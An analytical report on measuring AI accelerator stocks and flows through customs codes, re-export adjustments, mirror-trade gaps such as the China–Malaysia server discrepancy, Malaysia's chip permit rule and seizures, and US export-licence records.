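The first thing to try is a longer national code. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, 8542.31.0040, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that most of these chips probably arrive inside graphics cards and servers. The ten-digit codes for servers don't separate AI hardware from other computers. The NVL72 rack's code is 8471.50.0150. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a single board computer from China* (2022) gives the same code to a hobbyist's computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, and its *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) gives it to a small PC motherboard. A national code narrows the data only if it separates AI hardware from everything else and importers apply it correctly.

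Price can help distinguish goods that share a customs code, since an AI server costs hundreds of times as much as a small computer. But customs tables give only an average price for each line, which can hide the servers. If a line contains 1,000 AI servers at $300,000 each and 99,000 small computers at $500 each, the average is about $3,500. That looks like a line of ordinary computers, although AI servers make up 86 per cent of its value. The method works better on the smallest groups of shipments available, such as one month's imports from one country through one port, because each group is less likely to mix different goods. It also assumes that a "unit" is always the same thing, which is untrue when trays and racks share a code.

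Value per kilogram avoids the problem of trays and racks, because a rack weighs more as well as costing more. A 130-kilogram server that costs $311,000 is worth about $2,400 a kilogram, and a 2-kilogram laptop that costs $800 is worth $400 a kilogram. An analyst could keep only the shipments worth more than, say, $1,500 a kilogram, assuming that nothing else in the tariff line is worth that much per kilogram. That assumption can fail under 8473.30, which also covers memory modules, especially when memory is scarce and expensive.

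Imports can also be filtered by exporting country. China makes 40 per cent of the world's exports of computers and their parts, according to World Trade Atlas, but sends few accelerators abroad. Leaving out imports from China and keeping those from Taiwan and Mexico therefore removes a lot of ordinary trade but few accelerators. The estimate will still miss accelerators that arrive through other countries. BACI, a widely used database of world trade, has no separate entry for Taiwan and includes it in "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), which is easy to overlook.

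A sudden break in a series can also be evidence if it coincides with the launch of a new product. US imports from Taiwan under 8471.50 rose from $2.1 billion in April 2025 to $5.9 billion in May, when Nvidia's Blackwell systems were reaching customers in volume. Part of that increase may have come from importers changing the code they declared, because imports under 8471.80 fell by $2.1 billion in the same month. The three codes together rose by only $1.9 billion, half of the increase under 8471.50. Tariffs can cause breaks too, and de Soyres and colleagues attribute part of the surge in early 2025 to companies that imported goods before the tariffs took effect.

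Private firms sell records of individual shipments, which come closest to identifying accelerators directly. These records can include the names of the buyer and seller and a written description of the goods, sometimes down to the model. But coverage is patchy. In the United States, the public records are ship manifests, and AI servers often travel by air. An analyst who scales up from these records assumes that the missing shipments resemble the recorded ones and that the exporter described the goods truthfully.

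### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 per cent more than in March 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The article also reports a rise of 55,117 per cent since March 2023, which implies exports of only about $3.4 million that month. Almost any new business would produce a large percentage increase from such a small base. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) repeated a claim from a post on X that in April Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of "GPUs", the graphics processors that include Nvidia's accelerators.

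The label "GPU" in the SemiWiki post is probably wrong. TrendForce itself notes that Taiwan's trade administration publishes these figures only by four-digit heading, and heading 8471 includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers. The post's text gives March's GPU imports as $1.96 billion, which is more than the $1.87 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for all computers that month. Adding the $61 million of computer parts that Taiwan sent Malaysia in March raises the computer figure to $1.93 billion, within 2 per cent of the post's figure. The post may well have labelled the combined total for computers and parts as GPUs.

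Even the figure for computers is uncertain. TrendForce puts it at $2.40 billion for March, up from $161 million a year earlier. Tom's Hardware cites the same Taiwanese agency but gives different figures for both years, so one of the two reports probably has the wrong month or category. There is better evidence for some surge, since Taiwan's finance ministry said that Malaysia became the island's fourth-largest export market in April, after China, the United States and Japan, according to Taipei Times (2025).

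Malaysia's own import figures are hard to reconcile with $1.87 billion of computers. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics, March 2025* (2025) gives capital-goods imports of 13.1 billion ringgit, down 19 per cent on the year. At about 4.4 ringgit to the dollar, the computers would be worth 8.2 billion ringgit, more than 60 per cent of that total, and imports of other capital goods would have had to fall very sharply. It is more likely that many of the computers arrived in April or that Malaysia counted them outside capital goods. Capital, intermediate and consumption goods together make up only 73 per cent of imports in these statistics, so the computers could be in the remaining 27 per cent.

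### From dollars to chips

To turn such a figure into a number of accelerators, an analyst can use the formula

> chips = (import value − baseline) ÷ price per server × chips per server

The baseline is an estimate of ordinary computer trade under the same code. For March 2025, there are two reasonable choices. One is the March 2024 export figure of $0.40 billion, but this may already include AI servers, in which case subtracting it would make the estimate of AI server exports too low. The other is the 2022 monthly average of $0.07 billion, from the series on SemiWiki. It predates the boom, but using it assumes that ordinary trade has not grown since.

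Server prices are also assumptions. At $25,000 to $32,000 per H100, plus 38 per cent for the rest of the server, a server with eight H100s costs $276,000 to $353,000. Both the chip price and the 38 per cent come from the estimate of world supply above. The same calculation gives $411,000 for a server with eight B200s. The table applies these prices to the $1.87 billion.

| Case | Baseline | Price per server | Servers | Chips | H100e |
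|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, H100s | $0.40 billion | $353,000 | 4,200 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| High, H100s | $0.07 billion | $276,000 | 6,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| B200s | $0.40 billion | $411,000 | 3,600 | 29,000 | 72,000 |

The B200 case has the fewest chips and the most computing power, so the choice of model matters as much here as in estimates from revenue. All three cases assume that everything above the baseline was AI servers. If half of it was storage equipment, laptops and ordinary servers, every result falls by half, and the number of chips could range from about 14,000 to 52,000.

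Reading the "GPU" label literally would have produced a much larger error for April. Dividing $2.74 billion by $28,200, the typical H100 price, gives 97,000 chips. Treating the $2.74 billion as the value of servers gives 53,000 to 77,000 chips, using either the 2022 or the 2024 monthly average as the baseline and making no allowance for ordinary computers.

TrendForce makes a similar mistake when it compares Malaysia's imports from February to April, worth $5.33 billion, with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the quarter. It puts the ratio at 13 per cent, though the figure is closer to 12. More importantly, the import value includes memory, processors and other parts that server makers buy from other suppliers. Dividing by 1.38 to remove these parts leaves at most $3.9 billion for the accelerators, or 9 per cent of Nvidia's expected revenue.

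Under these codes, Taiwan recorded a large increase in exports of computer hardware with Malaysia as the declared destination. The codes do not identify the chips or show whether the machines stayed in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) describes the country both as a growing centre for data centres and as a suspected route for Nvidia chips to China, and either would produce the same rise in exports. According to TrendForce, exports first surged in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls. That timing is consistent with diversion to China, but global demand for AI servers was also rising fast that year. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires evidence of what left Malaysia, starting with its re-exports.

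### Better codes

An analyst would not need most of these assumptions if AI accelerators had their own subheading. But a new line for chips alone under 8542.31 would fail in the same way as the American code for graphics processors, because most accelerators cross borders inside boards or servers, which would need matching lines. The definition would also have to be based on performance, since accelerators look much like other processors. Any performance threshold would soon be out of date.

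International revision is also slow, because new editions of the Harmonized System come out only every five or six years. The next takes effect in January 2028, and governments settled its text in 2025, so any proposal not already in it will probably have to wait until the 2030s. Countries can introduce a national code much faster, but careless wording can make it useless. The mining-card case also concerned an American tariff exemption for "accelerator modules", a category narrower than any ten-digit code. The definition covered boards that improve a computer's graphics, and Wang found that the Nvidia cards did not qualify.

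The United States came closer to a usable definition in January 2026, when it introduced a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) applies the tariff to goods under the same three codes that the Federal Reserve's economists chose. The goods must be, or contain, a chip whose performance falls within one of two ranges:

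- a total processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500 points, with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second
- a total processing performance of 20,800 to 21,100 points, with a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second

These ranges cover specific products. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* reports that the government's fact sheet names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 is as fast at arithmetic as the H200 but falls outside the ranges because its memory is slower. A B200, at about 2.5 H100e, scores nearly 40,000 points, far above both ranges. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the ranges are narrow because the tariff appears to target chips that pass through the United States for security testing on their way to China.

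Importers must use special reporting lines to declare whether goods under the three codes meet the specifications. Line 9903.79.01 is for goods subject to the tariff, and lines 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for goods that meet the specifications but are exempt because of their use, for example in a large American data centre. Adding these lines together would give the value of US imports containing H200s, MI325Xs or similar chips far more precisely than any ordinary customs code can.

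Everything else under the three codes goes into line 9903.79.02, which groups a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators with a mini-PC motherboard. Because Blackwell chips make up so much of the world's capacity, the provisions as issued in January miss much of the most important hardware. They also leave out bare chips under 8542.31. The specifications apply to the chip, so importers need not declare how many chips an article contains. The exemptions for use are harder to rely on because, as White & Case point out, the instructions do not specify what evidence an importer must provide. Ordinary trade tables follow the standard codes, so the public can use none of this unless the government publishes totals for the special lines.

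The tariff shows that a customs agency can ask importers about a chip's performance. To turn the provisions into a count, the government could replace the two ranges with a single minimum and require importers to state the number of accelerators in each shipment. Taiwan could ask its exporters for the same information, which would cover many more countries because most of the world's accelerators are first shipped from there.

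## Removing re-exports and comparing both sides of a trade

Even with an exact product code, customs statistics count border crossings, and many accelerators cross several borders before anyone uses them. The largest importers are therefore often not where the hardware ends up. Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion of processors and controllers in 2023, according to OEC, which was a fifth of the world total and four times as much as the United States. Singapore imported $27.0 billion, Mexico $13.4 billion, Malaysia $11.9 billion and Taiwan $10.6 billion. Merchants in Hong Kong and Singapore resell much of what they import, and factories in Mexico, Malaysia and Taiwan build imported chips into machines for customers abroad. Repeated crossings also inflate world totals. Miller notes that the figure of about $800 billion for world chip exports in 2023 is somewhat too high because UN data count shipments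 from Hong Kong to mainland China as exports.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that four South-East Asian countries are among the world's top eight importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies: Singapore (third), Malaysia (fourth), Thailand (fifth) and Indonesia (eighth). A high rank could mean that a country is installing the chips in data centres or that its traders are re-exporting them.

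### Retained imports

The part that stays in a country is its retained imports:

> retained imports = imports − re-exports

Suppose country A makes 1,000 servers and sells them all to a trading hub, B. Companies in B keep 300 and send the other 700 unchanged to country C.

| Country | Imports | Re-exports | Retained imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| C | 700 | 0 | 700 |
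| Total | 1,700 | 700 | 1,000 |

Imports total 1,700 servers even though A made only 1,000, because B and C both count the 700 that passed through B. Subtracting re-exports removes the double count and assigns each server to one country.

Trade tables are mostly in money, which makes the subtraction less exact because traders charge more for a server than they paid. If B's traders buy at $300,000 and sell at $330,000, B imports $300 million and re-exports $231 million. The difference is $69 million, or 230 servers at the import price, when 300 actually stayed. Had they re-exported 950 servers, B's retained imports would be negative. Hong Kong's statistics office deals with this by estimating the traders' margin and removing it first:

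> retained imports = import value − re-export value ÷ (1 + margin)

With a 10 per cent margin, the $231 million becomes $210 million, and the remaining $90 million is the right value for 300 servers.

Recording errors also distort the estimate more for a busy hub, because its retained imports are a small difference between two large numbers. If B imported 1,000 servers and re-exported 950, but its customs office missed 2 per cent of the re-exports, the calculation would give 69 retained servers instead of 50, an error of 38 per cent. For a place like Hong Kong, looking for the data centres and their power supply may work better than the subtraction.

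### Which country the tables name

Trade tables can name a partner country in three ways. The United Nations' manual *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2010 edition), which sets the recommended rules, defines them roughly as follows:

- The **country of origin** is where producers made the goods or last changed them substantially.
- The **country of consignment** is where the goods were dispatched from, provided that nobody sold them or changed their legal status in a country along the way.
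- The **last known destination** is the final country of delivery, as far as the exporter knows when the goods leave.

The manual recommends that countries list imports by origin, with consignment as additional information, and exports by last known destination. Countries that follow these rules can truthfully report different figures for the same trade. B's export table lists 700 servers going to C, but C's main import table lists those servers under A, where they were made, and none under B. A's export table shows 1,000 servers going to B, unless the seller in A knew from the start that C would get 700 of them, in which case it shows 300 for B and 700 for C.

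The manual excludes goods in transit, which cross a country only on the way to another, from both imports and exports. Goods in free zones are harder to handle because countries record them differently. Free zones are areas, often at ports and airports, where companies can store or process foreign goods without paying import duty. Countries that use the *general trade* system count goods when they enter the national territory, including free zones. Countries that use the strict form of the *special trade* system count goods only when customs releases them into the domestic market.

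The general and special trade systems both give correct retained imports for a server that arrives in a free zone and leaves again, as long as the country counts both movements or neither. But a data centre inside a free zone could hold thousands of accelerators that a strict special-trade table never shows as imports, so an analyst should check which system a country uses before accepting a low figure.

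### When assembly changes the goods

Re-export tables may miss imported chips that leave the country inside locally assembled servers. Suppose a rack assembly plant in Mexico, like the one described earlier, imports 1,800 trays with four accelerators each and ships out 100 racks of 72. If Mexico records the racks as domestic exports, its re-exports are zero and its retained imports are 1,800 trays. An analyst would then add 7,200 accelerators to Mexico's stock even though all of them had left.

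The change of code causes a related error. A factory might import accelerator boards under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, and export finished servers under 8471.50. Code by code, its country seems to accumulate boards and to export servers that it never imported. Adding the codes together helps, but the servers also contain processors, memory and power supplies, so their export value can exceed the import value of the boards even if some boards stayed behind. The safest method is to convert everything into accelerators first:

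> retained accelerators = accelerators imported in any form − accelerators exported in any form

This requires an assumption about how many accelerators each exported machine contains, and finding that number is usually the part of the estimate that takes the most work.

Assembly can change the declared origin too, and countries may disagree about when it does. Another country might not follow the US ruling that the Mexican racks are still Taiwanese, because World Trade Organization members have never finished the common rules of origin they began negotiating in the 1990s. The same server might therefore count as Malaysian in one country's import table and Taiwanese in another's.

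### The mirror comparison

Two countries normally record the same trade, one as exports and the other as imports. Economists call the pair mirror statistics and compare them by calculating

> gap = importer's figure − exporter's figure × (1 + freight and insurance rate)

The adjustment is needed because the UN manual recommends valuing exports as they leave the exporting country and imports as they arrive, so only the import value includes freight and insurance between the two countries. Analysts have often assumed that these add 10 per cent to the value of goods in general. AI servers are worth far more per kilogram than most goods, so their true rate is lower. At an assumed air-freight price of $10 a kilogram, sending the 130-kilogram, $311,000 server from the previous section would cost $1,300, or 0.4 per cent of its value.

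A gap has many ordinary causes, and an analyst should check these before suspecting anyone of evasion.

| Cause | Effect on the gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goods leave in one period and arrive in the next | Either direction, but small over a long period | Compare several years, or shift one series by a month |
| The two countries use different codes | Either direction, and possibly very large | Add up all the codes that might apply |
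| The importer records origin and the exporter records destination | Positive for the country that made the goods, negative for the hub | Use imports by country of consignment; look at exports to hubs |
| One country leaves out transit or free-zone trade | Positive if the exporter leaves it out | Compare the two countries' trade systems |
| A trader in a third country resells the goods at a profit | Positive | Compare quantities or weights |
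| A country withholds figures to protect a company's privacy | Either direction | Look for missing months or codes |

Differences in how two countries classify the same goods can alone create a very large gap between their trade figures. In the Taiwan–US figures for early 2025, the gap under the server code, 8471.50, is $8.5 billion over seven months, but it almost disappears when the three computer codes are combined. An analyst who looked only at the server code might have wrongly concluded that billions of dollars' worth of servers had left Taiwan unrecorded.

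### How economists use the gaps

Economists have used mirror statistics to look for customs fraud since at least 1964, when Jagdish Bhagwati's *On the Underinvoicing of Imports* compared Turkey's import records with its partners' export records. The best-known modern study, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. More value was missing from China's records for products with higher Chinese taxes, and each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a 3 per cent increase in evasion. The gap for a product was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as those lower-taxed products.

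Fisman and Wei's result is convincing because, across many products, the gaps are larger where taxes are higher. Late shipments and differences in freight costs affect most goods, but there is little reason for their effects to follow tax rates. A single gap between two countries' figures is less convincing because it can't show such a pattern.

Fisman and Wei's work also shows which side of a trade is likely to be missing. A tariff gives the importer a reason to hide goods, which makes the importer's figure too low and the gap negative, while an export ban gives the exporter a reason to hide them, which makes the gap positive. They studied the second case in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009), using antiquities, which many countries restrict from export but buyers can declare openly in the United States. They found that the more corrupt the exporting country was, the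 more American import figures exceeded its own export figures. The same test found no such pattern for toys, which people have little reason to smuggle out of a country.

AI accelerators resemble antiquities more than taxed goods, because the restrictions are on exports and servers enter China free of tariffs under a World Trade Organization agreement. A Chinese importer might therefore declare a server even if the exporter had reason to conceal it.

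### China's server imports from Malaysia

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI Data Insight by Juniewicz published on 17 September 2026, reports a gap of this kind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz describes the $3.2 billion difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. The cautious wording is appropriate because other explanations could produce the same two numbers.

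Freight can't explain much of the gap. Even if it adds 10 per cent, Malaysia's figure rises only to $0.66 billion, which leaves a gap of $3.14 billion. Timing can't explain much either, because goods take days or a few weeks to travel from Malaysia to China and the comparison covers two years.

Differences in customs coding could explain more of the gap. If Malaysian exporters declared servers as computer parts and Chinese importers declared them as servers, the gap would appear without any illegal trade. But China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, whereas the largest difference in the Taiwan–US comparison, under 8471.80, was less than fourfold. Misclassification would have to be unusually lopsided to explain the larger gap. Comparing Malaysia's and China's figures across all three computer codes would test this. If the gap nearly closed, as it did for Taiwan and the United States,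 coding would be the likely explanation.

The most important complication for both readings is that China records imports by country of origin. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's table under Taiwan. If diverted servers make up the $3.2 billion, importers must have declared Malaysia as the origin. They could have done so correctly if a Malaysian factory had done enough work on the servers, or wrongly by naming the country the goods had just left. The smuggling explanation therefore needs an assumption about declared origin that the headline figures do not establish.

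Recording imports by origin is also the best innocent explanation for the gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. Suppose a factory in Johor, Malaysia, builds servers with no controlled chips and sells them to a distributor in Hong Kong, who later sells them to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, the last destination the exporter knew of, while China records an import of Malaysian origin. The full value of the servers is then part of the gap, even though everyone declared them truthfully.

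Malaysia makes enough servers for this to be possible. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production at its rack-assembly plant in Johor in 2023, and the American company Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. At an assumed price of $200,000 per rack of ordinary servers, $3.2 billion would buy 16,000 racks, or just over three months of Super Micro's maximum output. These figures don't show that Super Micro sold that many racks to China by any route, but its capacity doesn't rule it out. Malaysia's total exports to Hong Kong grew in December 2025 while those to China fell, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia, but one month's trade in all goods is very weak evidence about servers.

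Three further comparisons could separate the explanations much better:

- **Hong Kong's re-exports.** Hong Kong publishes re-exports by both origin and destination. Subtracting the Malaysian servers that it sent to mainland China would remove that part of the innocent trade from the gap. Chinese declaration forms also ask where goods were dispatched from, so Chinese customs could answer the question directly by publishing server imports on that basis.
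- **Unit values.** At $276,000 or more for a server with eight H100s, $3.8 billion buys fewer than 14,000 servers. At $10,000 for an ordinary server, it buys 380,000. The quantities in China's import table should show which is closer, although a mixture of the two would be harder to interpret.
- **An equivalent of the toys.** Laptops and other uncontrolled computers also travel from Malaysia to China. If the gap for those goods was just as large in proportion, the likely cause would be how the two countries record trade. If it was small, the smuggling explanation would be stronger.

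Evidence from outside the trade tables shows that some restricted hardware did take this route. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had traced equipment reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte matched the equipment by serial numbers, which, unlike customs tables, identify individual machines. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the system was a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and that Gigabyte had originally shipped it legally, as a sample. But one rack is little evidence about the $3.2 billion, and if the importer truthfully declared it as Taiwanese, China's figure for Malaysia does not include it.

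Records of individual shipments also show diversion, but on a far smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the gap. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the true volume, because it used a six-month window of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. The small total is therefore only weak evidence against the larger figure.

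Malaysia received enough hardware for diversion on this scale. Taiwan sent it $4.9 billion of goods in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to figures repeated by TrendForce. The gap equals 28 per cent of that total. TrendForce labelled the goods "GPU", but the figures probably cover computers and their parts. Smuggling is therefore a possible explanation, but these figures don't show that it is the correct one.

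Together, the gap and the Gigabyte rack make it very likely that diversion through Malaysia was more than occasional. The $3.2 billion figure would be too high if it includes ordinary servers or goods resold through Hong Kong, and too low if other diverted servers entered China under their true Taiwanese origin or without any declaration.

### Using the gap in an estimate

If the whole gap consists of servers with eight H100s, at the prices used earlier, it represents 73,000 to 93,000 accelerators and the same number of H100e. If it consists of B200 servers, it represents 62,000 accelerators, or about 156,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling to China through 2025, so this route could account for 11 to 24 per cent of the total, or almost none if the innocent explanations are right.

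The $3.2 billion gap belongs in the stock equation as unrecorded inflow only if the analyst has built China's imports from the exporting countries' records. Chinese customs recorded the $3.8 billion, so an estimate that starts from Chinese import data already includes it under imports, and adding the gap would count the same servers twice.

For Malaysia, the analyst has to make the opposite correction and subtract servers that left without appearing in its export records, because they are still counted in its retained imports. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. If the whole gap was diverted AI servers, and the estimate does not already allow for diversion, 23 to 34 per cent of those accelerators went on to China. The error could therefore be very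 large for Malaysia even though it is modest for China.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Fortune reported that by March 2025 the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry introduced a rule requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Transshipment means moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to their destination.

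Sources differ on when exporters must notify the Malaysian authorities. Szkutak (2025), in *Malaysia will require trade permits for U.S. AI chips*, writes that anyone who exports or transships such chips must give at least 30 days' notice. Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) describes a permit requirement, plus advance notice if misuse or diversion is suspected. The narrower account fits the law better. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items when the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. Analysts could use the notices to count exports only if exporters had to report every shipment.

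The rule is useful mainly because it covers transit. Trade statistics leave out goods that only pass through a country, so before July 2025 an accelerator could cross Malaysia without appearing in any Malaysian table. A permit application should now identify the goods, the quantity and the recipient before the goods move, and the requirement depends on the type of chip, whatever customs code the exporter uses. If Malaysia published totals by destination, analysts could compare them with China's imports, though they would still have to allow for permits that exporters obtained and never used.

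The permits cannot show what caused the $3.2 billion gap, because the rule was in force for less than six of the 24 months compared. The monthly gap can still be compared before and after the rule began in July 2025. Ordinary servers need no permit, so if the gap came from legitimate trade in them, it should have stayed much the same. A sharp fall would suggest that the rule deterred diversion, though traders might only have moved to another country. No change could mean either that the trade was legitimate or that smugglers ignored the rule.

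Some clearly ignored it. On 5 June 2026, customs officers seized 72 servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The declaration listed them as computer components and gave Malaysia as the transit destination, according to *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*, a report by the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. On 15 October, officers seized another 30 servers in the same zone. Associated Press reports that the papers described these as electric components and that they were bound for another Asian country, which officials did not name.

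Shipments like these could easily produce a mirror gap. Malaysia's tables would show components, or nothing if the goods counted as transit, while the destination might record servers. The October shipment was worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 a server, close to the $411,000 estimated earlier for a server with eight B200s. The June servers were worth only about $180,000 each, so they may have held fewer or older chips, or someone may have understated their value. Officials have not disclosed the models in either case.

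The seizures are too few to indicate the size of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs has linked one network to seizures totalling more than $25 million in at least five cases. That is less than 1 per cent of the 2024–25 gap, and nobody knows what fraction of diverted shipments customs catches.

Malaysia's powers over re-exports also remain uncertain. In December 2026 The Rakyat Post reported that the government had acknowledged having no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips. That is hard to reconcile with two seizures for lack of a permit, unless the government meant that AI chips were still not on the list of strategic items and that it could rely only on section 12. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share the checks it makes on them. With those names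 and the machines' serial numbers, officials could visit the buyers and count the servers still there. This would measure Malaysia's retained imports without using China's figures.

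## Reading export-licence records

The United States has an older and much larger set of permit files than Malaysia. An exporter that needs a US licence must tell BIS what it wants to send, how much and to whom before the goods move. Licence files can therefore show the chip model and the buyer's name, which customs tables leave out. But a licensed shipment may never happen, and since 2022 most of the world's accelerators have not needed a licence to reach their users.

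### What an application contains

Exporters apply for licences through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. The application names the purchaser, the company that will receive the goods (the "ultimate consignee"), the end user and any intermediaries, which can all be different companies in different countries. The addresses of the consignee and end user matter most for estimating a national stock, because the purchaser may only be an invoicing office, as many of Nvidia's customers in Singapore are. The application also gives the goods' export-control classification, quantity, value and intended use.

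Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, an exporter applying for a licence to sell AI chips must also attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. This discourages applications for sales with no real buyer. But the order may be contingent on BIS's approval, so a buyer risks little by ordering more than it expects to get.

For some chips the file also contains a figure that would help in estimating the American stock. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to send the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). One condition, set out in the Federal Register (2026), is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau be no more than half of total shipments to customers in the United States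 for use there. The applicant must therefore state how many units it has shipped to American users, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, so BIS probably knows the number of H200s in the United States better than any outside analyst. Outsiders can also use the cap to calculate a minimum for American shipments. If Nvidia had legally sent 100,000 H200s to China, at least 200,000 must have gone to users in the United States.

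BIS can approve an application, usually with conditions, deny it, or return it without action. It typically returns an application, closing the file without a decision, when the application is incomplete, the shipment needs no licence or the applicant withdraws. The exporter can apply again, so an analyst should not count a returned application as a denial. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS closed 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies, approving 192, denying 19 and returning 31, according to Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023).

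Published totals sometimes combine denied, revoked and returned applications. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on its Entity List, the main US export blacklist. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. The unsuccessful applications averaged $421 million each and the approved ones $127 million. BIS may have been stricter with large requests, or exporters may have inflated requests that they expected BIS to cut. Either way, the total value requested is a poor measure of what companies will eventually buy.

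### What the exporter files when goods ship

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files a separate declaration, called Electronic Export Information, with the government. Each declaration covers one shipment and lists the goods, their value, the recipient, the destination and any licence number. The Census Bureau compiles US export statistics from these declarations.

An export licence sets the maximum an exporter may ship, and customs declarations record how much of that was shipped. Officials can match the two by licence number. Outsiders see neither document, so they have to compare a leaked or released licence total with a customs table that mixes accelerators with other goods.

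Many licensed shipments have no US declaration. The United States claims authority under its foreign direct product rule over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The version for advanced chips, in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, covers goods bound for anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this scope in November 2026, when it rescinded most of the rest of the *AI Diffusion Rule*.

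Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends a server with eight B200s straight to Indonesia. The exporter may need permission from BIS, but the server never enters the United States. Taiwan records an export and Indonesia records an import, while US trade statistics omit the shipment. The right comparison for BIS approvals is therefore with Taiwan's exports to Indonesia, or with Indonesia's imports from all countries. Comparing them with US exports to Indonesia could make the licences look almost unused, even if exporters had shipped everything from Taiwan.

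Licensed H200s for China are an exception, because they must pass through the United States for testing. They should then appear in three places: the licence file, the special tariff line for dutiable chips described earlier, and US exports of foreign goods, which the Census Bureau reports separately from exports of American-made goods. In the export table, the analyst should add Hong Kong to mainland China, because a licence for "China" covers both. Shipments of accelerators worth billions of dollars in one quarter should be visible there even under a broad customs code.

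### Who may see the files

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects licence information from public disclosure. But according to BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the agency provides protected information to Congress when the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of an appropriate committee asks for it. The committee may then publish the information if it determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest", a test quoted in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

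BIS usually publishes only totals. The figures for 2018 to 2023 come from a summary that BIS (2024) prepared at the request of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Such totals are almost useless for counting accelerators because they combine all kinds of goods. BIS approved 113 licences to supply Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, but 80 of them covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because Huawei was on the blacklist, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, Up News Info's copy of a 2021 Reuters report.

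That information became public because the committee voted to release it. The Commerce Department objected that an "arbitrary snapshot" could mislead and said that exporters use only about half of all licences. BIS added that approvals alone gave no meaningful insight into exports to the two companies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Licences are generally valid for four years, so an exporter may ship long after approval. The department was defending itself against criticism and had a motive to play down its approvals, but its warning has proved sound. For the H200, the gap between approvals and sales was even wider.

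### The release of November 2026

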